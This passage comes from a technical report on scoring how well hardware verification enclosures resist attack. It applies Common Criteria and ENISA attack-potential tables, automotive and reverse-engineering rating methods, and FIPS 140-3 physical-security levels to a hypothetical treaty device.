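| Access: one sample | Non-functional | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional | 2 | 2 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | No equipment | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard equipment | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised equipment | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke equipment | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple types of bespoke equipment | 7 | 8 |
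| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy: less than an hour | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate: less than a day | 2 | 3 |
| | Difficult: at least a week | 4 | 5 |
| | None | Not exploitable | Not exploitable |

A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware but is good enough for studying the mechanical design. A functional sample has the final firmware but no genuine keys, so it would not work in real use. A fully operational sample would work in real use, which for the example enclosure means that the inspectorate would accept its signature.

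If an attack needs several samples of one type, the laboratory multiplies that type's points by 1.5 for two samples, 2 for three or four, 4 for five to ten, and 5 for more than ten. It must also check whether using better samples would lower the score. For example, two non-functional and two functional samples total 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 points, but four functional samples would also work and total only 4, so the score is 4.

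### Which scores pass

The laboratory scores only the attacks that work, and a product fails at its claimed AVA_VAN level if even one of them scores too low for that level. Suppose a laboratory finds nine working attacks on a security box that score 40 points each and a tenth that scores 26. Because of the tenth, the box can pass at level 4 but not at level 5.

The table below shows the highest AVA_VAN level a product can meet given the score of its easiest attack path, with each scheme's own label in brackets.

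| Highest AVA_VAN level | General methodology | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 (Basic) | 0–15 (No rating) | 0–13.5 (No rating) |
| 2 | 10–13 (Enhanced-Basic) | 16–20 (Basic) | 14–15.5 (Basic) |
| 3 | 14–19 (Moderate) | 21–24 (Enhanced-Basic) | 16–24.5 (Enhanced-Basic) |
| 4 | 20–24 (High) | 25–30 (Moderate) | 25–34.5 (Moderate) |
| 5 | 25 or more (Beyond High) | 31 or more (High) | 35 or more (High) |

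The labels are easy to misread because "High" describes the attacker who can carry out the attack in the general methodology, but the attacker whom the product can withstand in the EU tables. Common Criteria gives the example of a product that claims AVA_VAN.5 but falls to an attack worth 21 points. A High attacker can carry out that attack, so the product withstands only Moderate attackers and fails. To pass at level 5 under the general methodology, every successful attack has to be Beyond High. A product whose best known attack is rated "High" therefore fails at level 5 under the general methodology but passes under the EU tables.

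The bands also differ in width, so moving up one grade can take one extra point or ten. In the security-box table, Basic runs from 14 to 15.5 points and Moderate from 25 to 34.5.

The pass rule assumes that the laboratory has found the weakest path. Common Criteria warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, can make each other easier to exploit and lower the overall rating. Such a combination needs its own score as a complete path.

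### A score for the example enclosure

A hypothetical attack on the example enclosure takes more than a month to work out and requires experts in several fields, restricted design information, four functional enclosures and bespoke equipment. With the resulting script, one expert can repeat the attack within a day on a fully operational enclosure, using specialised equipment. The window of opportunity during exploitation is moderate, meaning the attacker needs less than a day of access but runs some risk of being noticed.

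| Phase | What the attack needs | Security-box points | Smartcard points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | More than a month | 5 | 5 |
| | Multiple experts | 5 | 7 |
| | Restricted knowledge | 2 | 2 |
| | Four functional samples | 4 | 0 |
| | Bespoke equipment | 5 | 5 |
| | Unlimited window | 0 | Not scored |
| | Subtotal | 21 | 19 |
| Exploitation | Up to a day | 2 | 3 |
| | One expert | 3 | 4 |
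| | No information beyond the script | 0 | 0 |
| | One operational sample | 4 | 0 |
| | Specialised equipment | 4 | 4 |
| | Moderate window | 3 | Not scored |
| | Subtotal | 16 | 11 |
| Total | | 37 (High) | 30 (Moderate) |

If this is the weakest path, the enclosure can pass at AVA_VAN.5 with the security-box table but only at AVA_VAN.4 with the smartcard table. The smartcard table does not formally apply to the enclosure and is here only to show how much a grade depends on the choice of table, since the attack and the device are the same in both columns.

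Most of the difference comes from access. The security-box table gives 8 points for the samples and 3 for the window of opportunity, while the smartcard table gives nothing for either. This is reasonable for smartcards, which an attacker can often buy by the dozen. The smartcard table gives 4 more points for expertise and quick exploitation combined, so its total is 7 points lower. Its threshold for High is 4 points lower, which offsets only part of that difference.

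The 11 points for access are based on an attacker who has to obtain enclosures and avoid being noticed near them. That hardly describes a host state, which has spare enclosures in storage and guards the site itself.

With the general table, the score depends on how much longer than a month identification takes. If the whole attack takes six weeks, it scores 7 points for time, 8 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 7 for equipment and 1 for easy access. The total is 26, just inside the Beyond High range. If the attack takes more than six months, the time points rise to 19 and the total to 38. The security-box score is 37 in both cases.

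All these scores are for defeating a single enclosure. Exploitation means repeating the attack on one more unit, but the violation that matters in the example specification requires 20 defeated enclosures at once. The total of 37 does not include the work of repeating the attack on the other 19.

The score can also depend on the edition of the table. Both EU tables are version 2, dated February 2025, and the group of national authorities that oversees the scheme endorsed them in March 2025. But according to the notice in each document, version 2 becomes binding only after the European Commission adds it to the scheme's implementing regulation. A developer should check the regulation's current annex before relying on these scores. The revision of the security-box document updated the rules for samples, which account for 8 of the enclosure's 37 points.

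### Where judgement enters

Adding the points is simple, but the laboratory has to choose a level for each factor, and the definitions do not always determine which one applies. For security boxes, a moderate window of opportunity means less than a day of access and a difficult one means at least a week, so an attack that needs three days falls between the two. During exploitation, the two levels differ by 2 points, which is enough to move a path from 33 to 35 and so from Moderate to High.

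Equipment ratings also vary between schemes and over time. The smartcard rules from ENISA use the purchase price as the main guide. Equipment is standard up to 10,000 euros, specialised from 10,000 to 200,000 euros, and bespoke above that. The security-box rules mention price and availability but set no price limits. They also list a 3-D X-ray tomograph as bespoke, while the smartcard rules list a 3-D X-ray workstation as specialised. In either scheme, the laboratory may lower the rating of a bespoke machine that an attacker can rent. The same machine may receive fewer points in a few years as prices fall and rental services appear.

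A few such decisions can change the example enclosure's grade. Each row below changes one decision and keeps the rest of the attack the same.

| Changed judgement | Security-box table | Smartcard table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 (High) | 30 (Moderate) |
| The experts' fields are too similar to count as multiple experts | 34 (Moderate) | 28 (Moderate) |
| The bespoke equipment is easy to rent and counts as specialised | 35 (High) | 28 (Moderate) |
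| Identification takes more than four months, and measurements support this estimate | 37 (High) | 31 (High) |
| Exploitation and access take three days | 38 or 40 (High) | 31 (High) |

The second row matters most for the enclosure. Suppose the attack needs an expert in materials and an expert in precision machining. Two laboratories could agree on every physical fact about the attack and still grade the enclosure differently, because a laboratory that treats these as separate fields gives it the highest grade and one that treats them as the same field does not.

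Evaluators must explain their scores in a technical report, including the scores for exploitation, which they often estimate without carrying out that phase in full. The developer can challenge the scores before certification. The developer, the laboratory and the certification body settle the final result through discussion, and if they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

Such discussions can correct mistakes, because the developer knows the product well and may notice a difficulty that an evaluator overlooked. But the developer also has a commercial reason to argue for more points, and the eventual user has no formal part in the discussions. For a treaty device, the states would have to agree on whose certification body makes the final decision. The inspectorate would also need to see the score for each factor, because an AVA_VAN.5 certificate would look the same whether the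 weakest path scored 35 or 60.

### The risk of being noticed

The window of opportunity is the factor closest to what the inspectorate wants to know, which is how likely an attack is to be detected. Both Common Criteria and ENISA include it because long access to a device can increase the likelihood of detection. But both count that risk as part of the attacker's effort. An attack that needs more time beside a guarded device gets more points, just as it would if it needed better equipment. The score does not estimate how often somebody would notice the attack.

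The levels depend mainly on how long the attacker needs access, and little on how closely anyone is watching. For example, an attack that takes half a day beside an enclosure gets 3 points for a moderate window during exploitation, provided there is some risk of detection. The score is the same whether guards pass once a day or once a week, although daily patrols could be several times more likely to interrupt the attack.

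If the surroundings leave too little time for the attack, the laboratory rates the window of opportunity as "none" and treats the path as not exploitable. Common Criteria gives the example of a site where regular patrols prevent the two weeks of undetected access an attacker needs. In effect, the laboratory makes a yes-or-no decision about whether the attack would be detected.

The window of opportunity factor also covers only the risk of detection during access. It does not include the chance that an inspector finds a faint mark on the resealed enclosure eight months later. The security target can require that a successful attack also go undetected in a later examination, as the specification of the example enclosure does. The laboratory then has to count the work of hiding the traces as part of the attack path, which may add hours, equipment or another field of expertise.

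Even then, the laboratory has to decide whether the repaired enclosure would pass the examination. The tables have no place to enter a probability of detection, such as a one-in-three chance that inspectors would recognise the repair. Common Criteria lets an evaluator justify a different rating when an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, but it assigns no points to the probability itself.

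## Rating a device that nobody has attacked

The example enclosure's score of 37 points under the security-box table was based on a hypothetical attack. Nobody had opened an enclosure, timed the work or found out which machines it takes. A laboratory that had spent months doing all this could have reached the same total, so the inspectorate could not tell from the number whether anyone had tried the attack.

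Every score should therefore be labeled "demonstrated" if someone has carried out the whole attack, "extrapolated" if they have carried out part of it and worked out the rest from measurements, or "imagined" if they have only read the design and estimated what each step would take.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists a demonstrated attack on a car's instrument cluster. The attackers briefly disturbed the supply voltage just as the device checked whether they had permission to read its memory. They needed about three days and 300,000 attempts to copy the complete firmware. An evaluator can enter figures like these in a scoring table with little argument, but the proposed verification devices have no record of demonstrated attacks to provide them.

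### What a laboratory does before it grades

A laboratory begins by searching for weaknesses. For smartcards, ENISA publishes a catalogue of attacks that the laboratory has to consider for every product. It includes cutting or adding wires inside the chip, disturbing the chip to cause an error that helps the attacker, measuring its power consumption to work out a key, and misusing functions left over from factory testing. The laboratory selects the relevant attacks to carry out, in agreement with the certification body, and ENISA encourages it to look for new ones.

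The catalogue gives three ways to get past a sensor: disconnecting it, changing its behaviour, or finding a gap in what it monitors or when. The example enclosure has sensors for the mesh, the temperature and the supply voltage, so an evaluator would ask what an attacker could do to the guarantee processor without changing any of those three.

The evaluators then attack the product themselves in penetration tests. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements* (an ITSEF is an evaluation laboratory) requires evaluators of security boxes to be able to read the source code of the device's microcontroller and write their own attack software.

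Fault attacks show why these tests take time. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) divides a fault attack into five steps. The attacker applies a physical stress, such as a voltage drop or a laser pulse. A memory cell in the processor then captures a wrong value, and an instruction uses that value. The attacker observes the effect and uses it to breach security, for example by skipping a password check. The stress needs the right timing and strength, and a laser must also hit the right spot. Many combinations of these settings do nothing or crash the chip.

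ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months, in addition to the vulnerability analysis that precedes it. It expects one to three person-months for a product built on a certified chip. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for chips in connected consumer and industrial devices, instead fixes the evaluation time in advance and focuses mainly on software attacks that an attacker could repeat on many devices.

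Evaluators are expected to spend three person-months on a smartcard chip. An enclosure with eight accelerators, a cooling loop and mesh in every wall could plausibly need more, and its evaluators would have fewer earlier products to learn from.

### Samples with the protections switched off

Open samples, which can have some protections switched off, make the search for an attack much faster. For example, evaluators trying to extract a key by shining light on the chip have to try many beam widths, energies, positions and timings, and a finished product may disable itself when it detects the attack. An open sample lets them search for weak spots without losing a chip at each mistake. They then attack only those spots on the normal product.

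With open samples, evaluators can also measure how much each protection contributes. They can switch off a countermeasure, see how strongly the chip leaks information about its key, and estimate how many measurements an attack would need with the countermeasure on.

The laboratory normally scores an attack both with and without open samples and takes the lower score. ENISA makes an exception if the attack is not practical without an open sample, the public cannot get one, and the developer formally declares that units in the field do not offer the same function. The laboratory then rates the attack as not practical, even though it succeeded on the open sample. It also has to consider "sibling products", which are similar products on sale with fewer protections that an attacker could practice on instead.

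This exception would be risky for a verification device. Cankaya's attacker builds replicas, and a host state with the full design could build one without the sensors.

### When a laboratory may extrapolate

Evaluators rarely finish every attack they score. ENISA lets them stop once the attack clearly reaches something the product protects and an attacker could clearly and realistically complete it, but they must explain how. For example, they can stop after reading 12 of a key's 16 bytes, because an ordinary computer can try the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of the other four. If they have read only four bytes, the remaining 12 have about 8 × 10^28 possible values, which is too many to try, so they need another method before they can claim an attack.

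Evaluators also estimate how long the attack would take an outsider, which may differ from the time they spent. ENISA considers it unlikely that an evaluator will spend more than three months attacking a product, but the smartcard table has an entry for attacks that take more than four months. A laboratory may use that entry only if it has measurements showing how the attack time grows. Intuition or a single lucky success is not enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory must do extra tests, which cannot replace other planned attacks.

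Suppose the guarantee processor in the example enclosure signs both its hourly "all OK" signal and its weekly count, which makes 169 signatures a week. A laboratory with an open sample that signs on command measures the power consumption during each signature and recovers the key after 4,000 signatures, collected in one afternoon. An attacker watching an enclosure in normal use would need about 24 weeks to collect as many. If the attack took 50,000 signatures, collecting them would take almost six years. ENISA suggests that a smartcard attack is generally not practical if it takes longer than three to five years.

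Both estimates assume that the attacker cannot make the enclosure sign more often. If restarting the guarantee processor produces an extra signature, the 24 weeks could shrink to days. The laboratory should test this too, because it would affect the result more than a small error in the number of signatures.

### Rating from a design alone

Carmakers regularly rate attacks on products that do not exist yet. A UN regulation requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a vehicle type can be approved, and the standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do one. Assessors rate the feasibility of each attack from very low to high. An easy attack has high feasibility, so a resistant device gets a low rating.

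The standard leaves the rating method open but gives three examples. Breier and Hou examined how each of them treats attacks on hardware.

In the attack-vector method, feasibility depends only on where the attacker has to be. It is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for any that needs physical access.

The second method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the computer industry uses to rate the severity of security flaws:

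E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attack vector, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U for whether another user has to do something. A physical attack has a V of 0.20, so E reaches only 0.91 when C, P and U are at their maximum. The method rates any E up to 1.05 as very low, so every physical attack is rated very low, as under the attack-vector method. A physical attack on a key behind an open test port therefore gets the same rating as one on a key inside a chip that a laboratory has thoroughly evaluated.

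The attack-potential method adds up points for the same five factors as the general Common Criteria table. A total of up to 13 means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The method can distinguish an open port from a hardened chip, but only if the assessors know how long the attack takes and what equipment it needs, and they cannot determine either from a design.

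Breier and Hou scored four attacks on hardware without specific protections, using factor levels that they derived from published attacks. The first attacker has to develop the method, while later attackers have the published instructions. A car's owner, or someone with a spare unit of the same type, has unlimited access. A workshop has access to the car for hours or days, and an unauthorised outsider has access for minutes or hours.

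| Attack | Attack-vector and CVSS methods | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower, unlimited access | Follower, workshop | Follower, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open test or programming port | Very low | 4 (high) | 3 (high) | 7 (high) | 13 (high) |
| Voltage disturbance during a permission check | Very low | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
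| Working out a key from power consumption | Very low | 14 (medium) | 8 (high) | 12 (high) | 18 (medium) |
| Electromagnetic pulse during a start-up or update check | Very low | 27 (very low) | 11 (high) | 15 (medium) | 21 (low) |

The electromagnetic attack gets all four possible ratings across the columns, although the device is the same in each. Most of the difference comes from one step in the points for time, from 4 for up to a month to 17 for up to six months. Evaluators using the Common Criteria tables for smartcards and security boxes don't have to choose between rating the first attacker and rating a follower, because they score both phases and add the points. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't separate the two phases.

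### No credit without evidence

Breier and Hou mainly argue that rating a hardware attack as very low in feasibility amounts to claiming that the device strongly resists it, whether or not anyone has checked. The assessor may only have meant that the attack sounds difficult. Their example is ThreatSurf, an automated method for rating attacks on cars. It assumes that extracting keys from a hardware security module always takes bespoke equipment and a difficult window of opportunity, so it rates the attack as very low in feasibility regardless of the module's quality.

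They propose giving a device no credit for resistance until the necessary evidence exists. Until then, the assessors use the follower's scores from the table above. They also assume the widest access any relevant attacker has, and treat design information as public unless there is evidence that attackers need controlled information and cannot recover it from a spare unit.

How much evidence a device needs depends on how much harm an attack could do and how far the attack reaches. If the harm is negligible, a written argument is enough. If the harm is severe but confined to one unit, the device needs at least a summary of an evaluation by the supplier or an outside laboratory. Assessors need test results they can review themselves if major or severe harm could spread to other units, or if the attack defeats a check that the device's other protections depend on. They also need these results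 if a summary would otherwise be enough but someone has published an attack on a similar component.

A description of the protections earns no credit, because it shows only that they exist, not that they work. Breier and Hou mention a cipher with a parity check, which detects a single changed bit but was ineffective against lasers, which typically change several neighbouring bits at once. Another protection shuffled the order of operations to hide the key, but the shuffling itself leaked information.

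The rule can change a rating considerably. In Breier and Hou's model of a car's central gateway, a hardware security module holds keys for authenticating messages. The attack on these keys scores 27 points (very low feasibility) with a relevant evaluation summary, but only 8 (high feasibility) without one.

Breier and Hou also reviewed ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a testing, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four attacked a cryptographic computation. They chose the ten deliberately and all ten succeeded, so these counts do not measure how common each kind of attack is. The counts also cannot be used to judge whether the rule requires too much testing, because no device in the set withstood attack.

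The rule makes sense for the example enclosure, but the scores are of limited use. They cover attacks that leave the hardware intact. Cutting through the mesh is invasive, and Breier and Hou say that invasive attacks need their own values. However, Breier and Hou would demand test results for a decision like the enclosure's check on software updates, because anyone who defeats that check can replace the program that counts operations.

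### Scoring a new technology

Quantum key distribution lets two parties agree on a secret key by sending very weak light signals. Someone who intercepts the signals and sends on copies adds noise, and if the two parties measure too much noise, they discard the key. *Experimental vulnerability analysis of QKD based on attack ratings* (Kumar, Mazzoncini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the attacker overloads the receiver's detector so that it reports less noise than there is. The receiver then accepts a key that the attacker can learn.

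They tried two ways of overloading the detector. In the coherent attack, the attacker shifts the copied signals themselves, which requires keeping their light waves in step with the receiver's laser. In the incoherent attack, the attacker simply shines a separate laser into the detector. Kumar and colleagues scored both with the general Common Criteria table:

| Factor | Coherent attack | Incoherent attack |
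|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Expert, 6 | Proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Restricted, 3 | Restricted, 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult, 10 | Moderate, 4 |
| Equipment | Bespoke, 7 | Specialised, 4 |
| Total | 26 (Beyond High) | 14 (Moderate) |

The coherent attack failed because the equipment corrected the drift between the light waves too slowly, and the remaining noise would have exposed the attacker. The 26-point rating therefore applies to an attack that might succeed with faster equipment. The incoherent attack met the conditions for success on links of 35 kilometres or more. Kumar and colleagues call it experimentally demonstrated, but they sent the copied signals and only simulated the interception, so it counts as extrapolated under the labels above.

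The rating left out elapsed time because the device was a laboratory system with no product life to judge a delay against, and its bands were lowered to compensate. This hides much of the uncertainty. In the full general table, time adds between 0 and 19 points, so the incoherent attack could score anything from 14 to 33. A product can pass at AVA_VAN.3 if its weakest path scores 14, and at AVA_VAN.5 if that path scores 33.

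Both attacks exploit the same weakness in the detector. An assessor who had thought only of the coherent attack would have scored it correctly, at 26 points, and mistakenly given the system the top rating. Anyone who grades a new verification device runs the same risk, because few people have yet looked for easier attacks.

### A score for reverse engineering

*CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig et al., 2026) proposes a separate score for attacks that involve reverse engineering a chip, which means recovering its design from the finished product. This matters for a verification device because a host state might have to understand the guarantee processor before changing it.

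CRESS describes how exploitable an attack is through five attributes: who the attacker is, how much of the design the attacker has to recover, how much of it is already public, how complex the remaining attack is, and whether the attacker has to infiltrate the supply chain. Each attribute has a value V between 0 and 1 and a weight w. The exploitability score is their weighted geometric mean:

(V₁^w₁ × V₂^w₂ × … × V₅^w₅)^(1 / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅))

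For attack complexity, V falls from 0.93 for an attack that a hobbyist could manage to 0.28 for one that needs practically unlimited resources, such as a state's. Because the formula multiplies the attribute values, a very low value for one attribute greatly lowers the whole score. In the Common Criteria tables, by contrast, an easy factor just adds no points.

The weights and most of the values come from interviews. Hepp and colleagues conducted 21, including one with each author, and could use 19 for most questions. They asked the experts to place each item on a line from "not critical" to "critical", then averaged the positions. The numbers therefore summarise expert opinion and are not based on how often attacks succeed.

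The final CRESS score runs from 0 to 10 and combines an attack's exploitability with the harm it would do. CRESS scored six example attacks between 2.17 and 7.36, while CVSS rated all six as medium. CRESS separates hardware attacks better, but its total cannot serve as a resistance grade. For example, stealing a circuit design is more exploitable than planting a hidden circuit in a chip (5.4 against 3.8), but it scores lower overall (2.17 against 4.15) because it does less harm.

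Hepp and colleagues also treat protections very differently from Breier and Hou. If any countermeasure against an attack exists, CRESS multiplies the exploitability part of the total by 0.63, however good the countermeasure is. It uses a single factor because the interviewees had rated different kinds of countermeasure about equally, and because a detailed list would soon have been out of date. This is convenient for comparing types of attack, but for a particular enclosure it would give the designer credit for installing a sensor that nobody had tried to defeat.

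### Whether raters agree

A grade is of little use to rival states if each state's experts would give a different one. None of these proposals measures how often independent raters would give the same attack the same score. Breier and Hou expect their explicit rules to improve consistency but leave testing this with independent teams of analysts to future work. In the quantum study, one author did all the rating.

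Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, from the car industry, who found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. The people Hepp and colleagues interviewed disagreed widely about how critical it is if the attacker is the chip's end user. Some stressed that malicious users are common, and others that a user can reach only a few chips. But this disagreement is about how much a factor should matter, and raters who agreed on the weights could still choose different levels for a particular attack.

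Certification would not show whether different laboratories would give a device the same rating, because the laboratory, the developer and the certification body settle disputes before the certificate appears. In a useful trial, several laboratories would receive the same design and test results, score the attacks separately, and compare their scores before any discussion. The states negotiating a treaty could run such a trial fairly cheaply, since nobody would have to build or break anything new.

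### A procedure for a provisional grade

Negotiators may need a grade before a laboratory can test a finished device. The following procedure combines the Common Criteria tables with Breier and Hou's rule to produce a working estimate, which nobody should present as a Common Criteria result.

1. List the complete attack paths, from preparation to a false report that survives the inspection. Start with the dull ones, such as test ports, service sockets and software updates.
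2. Score each factor as a range, from the lowest level that a critic could reasonably defend to the highest. Add up the low ends and the high ends for each path.
3. Find the weakest path. The device's score lies between the smallest of the low totals and the smallest of the high totals, provided the list is complete and the ranges are right.
4. Mark every factor that nobody has tested, and label each path as demonstrated, extrapolated or imagined.
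5. For each untested factor that could change the grade, name a test and say which result would change it.

Until the tests are done, the provisional grade is based on the lowest total estimated for any attack path. This is deliberately harsh because it assumes that every doubt about the weakest path favours the attacker, even though an attacker with less skill will usually need more time.

### The procedure applied to the example enclosure

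Four example attack paths show how this works. In the first, the attack that scored 37, the host state opens the case, rewires the connection between the accelerators and the guarantee processor, and reseals the case. The second uses the external socket through which inspectors measure the mesh. The specification does not list what else the socket connects to. If it connects to the guarantee processor, the host state might load a false counting program without opening anything. In the third, the host state uses an electromagnetic pulse from outside to make the processor accept a forged update. In the fourth, it recovers the signing key by taking measurements on the power cable.

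All four are imagined. The ranges below are illustrative judgements, using the security-box table from ENISA.

| Phase and factor | Rewiring | Socket | Pulse | Power cable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification: time | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 | Untested |
| Expertise | 2–5 | 1–2 | 2 | 2 | Untested |
| Knowledge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Restricted design documents |
| Samples | 2–8 | 2 | 2–4 | 2 | Untested |
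| Equipment | 3–5 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 1–3 | Untested |
| Window | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Spares in the host state's store |
| Exploitation: time | 2–3 | 0–2 | 2–3 | 2–7 | Untested |
| Expertise | 1–3 | 0–1 | 1–3 | 1–3 | Untested |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed to be in the script |
| Samples | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | One enclosure in use |
| Equipment | 4 | 2–4 | 4–6 | 2–4 | Untested |
| Window | 3–5 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 | Untested |
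| Total | 26–44 | 15–28 | 26–39 | 22–37 | |

The smallest low total is 15 and the smallest high total is 28, both for the socket. The provisional grade is therefore AVA_VAN.2, and the enclosure could reach level 4 at most. A better mesh would not change either figure.

At the low ends, the socket path is also no harder than any other path on any factor. In Breier and Hou's terms, it dominates the others. They advise closing such a path first and then rating the rest again, because an attacker has no reason to use a harder path to the same result.

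The tests can follow the same order:

| Test | Result that would change the grade |
|---|---|
| Trace the socket's wiring and try to reach the guarantee processor through it | If there is no route, the path disappears and the enclosure's range becomes 22–37, so the provisional grade rises to level 3 |
| Measure the power cable while an open sample signs on command, and try to trigger extra signatures on a normal unit | If the attack needs 24 weeks of normal signatures, that path's low total rises from 22 to 29; with the socket closed, the enclosure's range becomes 26–37 and the provisional grade level 4 |
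| Try to force a forged update with pulses from outside the closed case | If no pulse that the case lets through affects the check, the path disappears; if the attack works, the measured effort replaces the range |
| Open, rewire and reseal complete enclosures, then carry out the permitted examination | If the attack needs more than a month, multiple experts and bespoke equipment to work out, and an expert to repeat, that path's low total rises from 26 to 35, enough for level 5 |

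The socket test might take a few days with a circuit diagram and a prototype. The last test needs finished enclosures, which the laboratory will probably ruin while learning how to attack them. It also needs a team skilled enough that a failure to break in would be some evidence that the device resists attack.

Level 5 would be hard to reach even after expensive tests. If the tests showed that the pulse attack takes more than a month to develop and requires bespoke equipment in both phases and an expert for each repetition, its low total would rise from 26 to 34, one point below the Level 5 minimum. The laboratory would also have to show that the attacker uses up several enclosures while developing the attack, or that each repetition takes longer than a day.

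These ranges cover only the paths on the list. If someone thinks of a fifth path that scores 12, the enclosure no longer qualifies even for level 2. Before paying for the larger tests, the negotiators could give the design to a few outside teams and ask each for the easiest attack it can find.

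## Using the FIPS 140 physical-security levels

The example enclosure's provisional Common Criteria grade depended on guesses about attacks that nobody had tried. Assigning a FIPS 140 level takes fewer guesses because the laboratory checks the module against a list of required protections. This makes the levels easier to apply to a new design, but the inspectorate learns less from them about how hard the device is to defeat.

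FIPS 140-3, the current version, is a few pages long and takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, contains the tests. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), also known as Special Publication 800-140, sets out NIST's changes to some of these tests for the US programme.

### The four levels

A certificate gives the module's overall level and lists any areas that are exceptions to it. A module can have an overall level without having any physical protection. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, at overall level 1, with physical security marked "N/A". The inspectorate should therefore check the level for physical security.

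Each FIPS 140 level adds physical requirements to those of the level below. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for designers who use one of the company's chips, describes these requirements, as does a one-page summary by atsec, which tests cryptographic modules.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, and an opaque covering that hides the internal workings |
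| 3 | A strong case or coating; detection and response at removable covers and doors; openings that resist probes; individually identifiable seals; protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, or tests of what they do to the module |
| 4 | Detection and response over the entire enclosure; active protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages; protection against induced faults |

Level 3 requires identifiable seals because an attacker who breaks a plain seal can replace it with an identical one. If each seal has its own number, the attacker has to forge that particular seal or lift it without damage.

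Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in where the module must detect intrusion. At level 3, unscrewing the lid sets off the response, but drilling through a solid wall may not. At level 4, the module must also detect the drill, so designers put a conductive mesh in every wall.

### Heat, voltage and induced faults

Chips can malfunction when they are too hot or too cold, or when the supply voltage is wrong, and an attacker can create these conditions on purpose. One of the two ways a vendor can deal with this is environmental failure protection, a set of circuits that continuously measure temperature and voltage. If either leaves its normal range, the circuits shut the module down or erase its unprotected keys.

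In environmental failure testing, the laboratory takes the module outside its normal operating range and checks that it keeps working properly, shuts down or erases its keys. The module does not need circuits that detect these conditions. At level 3 the vendor may choose either the testing or the circuits, but level 4 requires the circuits.

Level 4 also requires protection against fault induction, the FIPS term for fault attacks such as laser pulses and brief voltage drops. Temperature and voltage sensors are not enough for this, because a sensor that takes a thousand readings a second can easily miss a disturbance lasting a millionth of a second, and it may not react to a laser at all.

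### Erasing the keys

Zeroisation means destroying keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. Modules at every level must provide a way to do this, and modules at levels 3 and 4 do it automatically when they detect tampering.

To check erasure, the tester gives the erase command, then tries to use each unprotected key the module held. The tester also checks that erasure finishes before an attacker could extract a key. Schaffer does not set a limit in milliseconds. The vendor must explain why its erasure time is short enough, and the tester must verify the explanation and ask for more information if anything is unclear.

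The erasure requirement exempts keys that a module stores in encrypted form and keys that sit in a smaller validated module inside it. This makes sense if the only danger is key theft, but it could make a verification device useless. If the guarantee processor is a chip with its own FIPS validation, the enclosure could leave the signing key in the chip when someone cuts the mesh and still meet the requirement. The host state could then rewire the accelerators' connection to the chip, which would sign false counts with a genuine key. The enclosure's specification has to require erasure after any intrusion, without this exemption.

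FIPS also allows vendors to rely on the module's operator to carry out erasure procedures. In the example data centre, the operator is the host state, and the inspectorate has no reason to believe its staff if they say they erased a retired enclosure's key. The host state could also use the erase command to disable an enclosure without touching the case, then report a malfunction. The inspectorate should control that command, and the device should record its use.

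### How the laboratory checks a module

For each requirement, ISO/IEC 24759 lists the information the vendor must supply and the tests the laboratory must do. Under Schaffer's rules, the tester must describe the method and results instead of just answering yes or no, and must also describe the tools used in any operational test.

For some of this work, the tester checks a diagram of the module's main components and their connections to each other and to outside equipment. Each connection must be labeled with the type of information it carries. This requirement would have helped with the example enclosure, whose specification doesn't say how the inspection socket is wired. The vendor would have had to show whether any of the socket's connections led to the guarantee processor.

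Other checks need the hardware itself. At levels 3 and 4, for example, the tester verifies the hardness of the case or coating at the lowest and highest temperatures that the vendor intends for operation, storage and distribution. A resin that is tough in a data centre might crack in the cold of an unheated lorry.

At level 3, the vendor describes how hard the case material is and explains why that is hard enough for the design. The tester then checks that the material matches the description. Suppose a skilled machinist could get through one vendor's case in a day and another's in three weeks. Both could pass at level 3 if they matched their vendors' descriptions and the laboratory accepted both explanations. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory would give the attack that took three weeks more points for time.

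FIPS results can still make an attack score more accurate. If a laboratory has measured how quickly the enclosure erases its key, evaluators don't have to guess whether a drill could reach the key first. Breier and Hou would give a device no credit for a description of its protections alone. A FIPS test report is stronger evidence than a description, but weaker than a failed attack by a capable team.

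### Leakage tests with fixed limits

FIPS 140-3 introduces non-invasive security, which means protection against attacks that leave the module closed, such as power measurement. NIST describes this as the main change from FIPS 140-2. According to atsec's summary, vendors at levels 1 and 2 must document their countermeasures and how effective they are, while levels 3 and 4 also require testing. ISO/IEC 17825 specifies how to do these tests and what counts as a pass.

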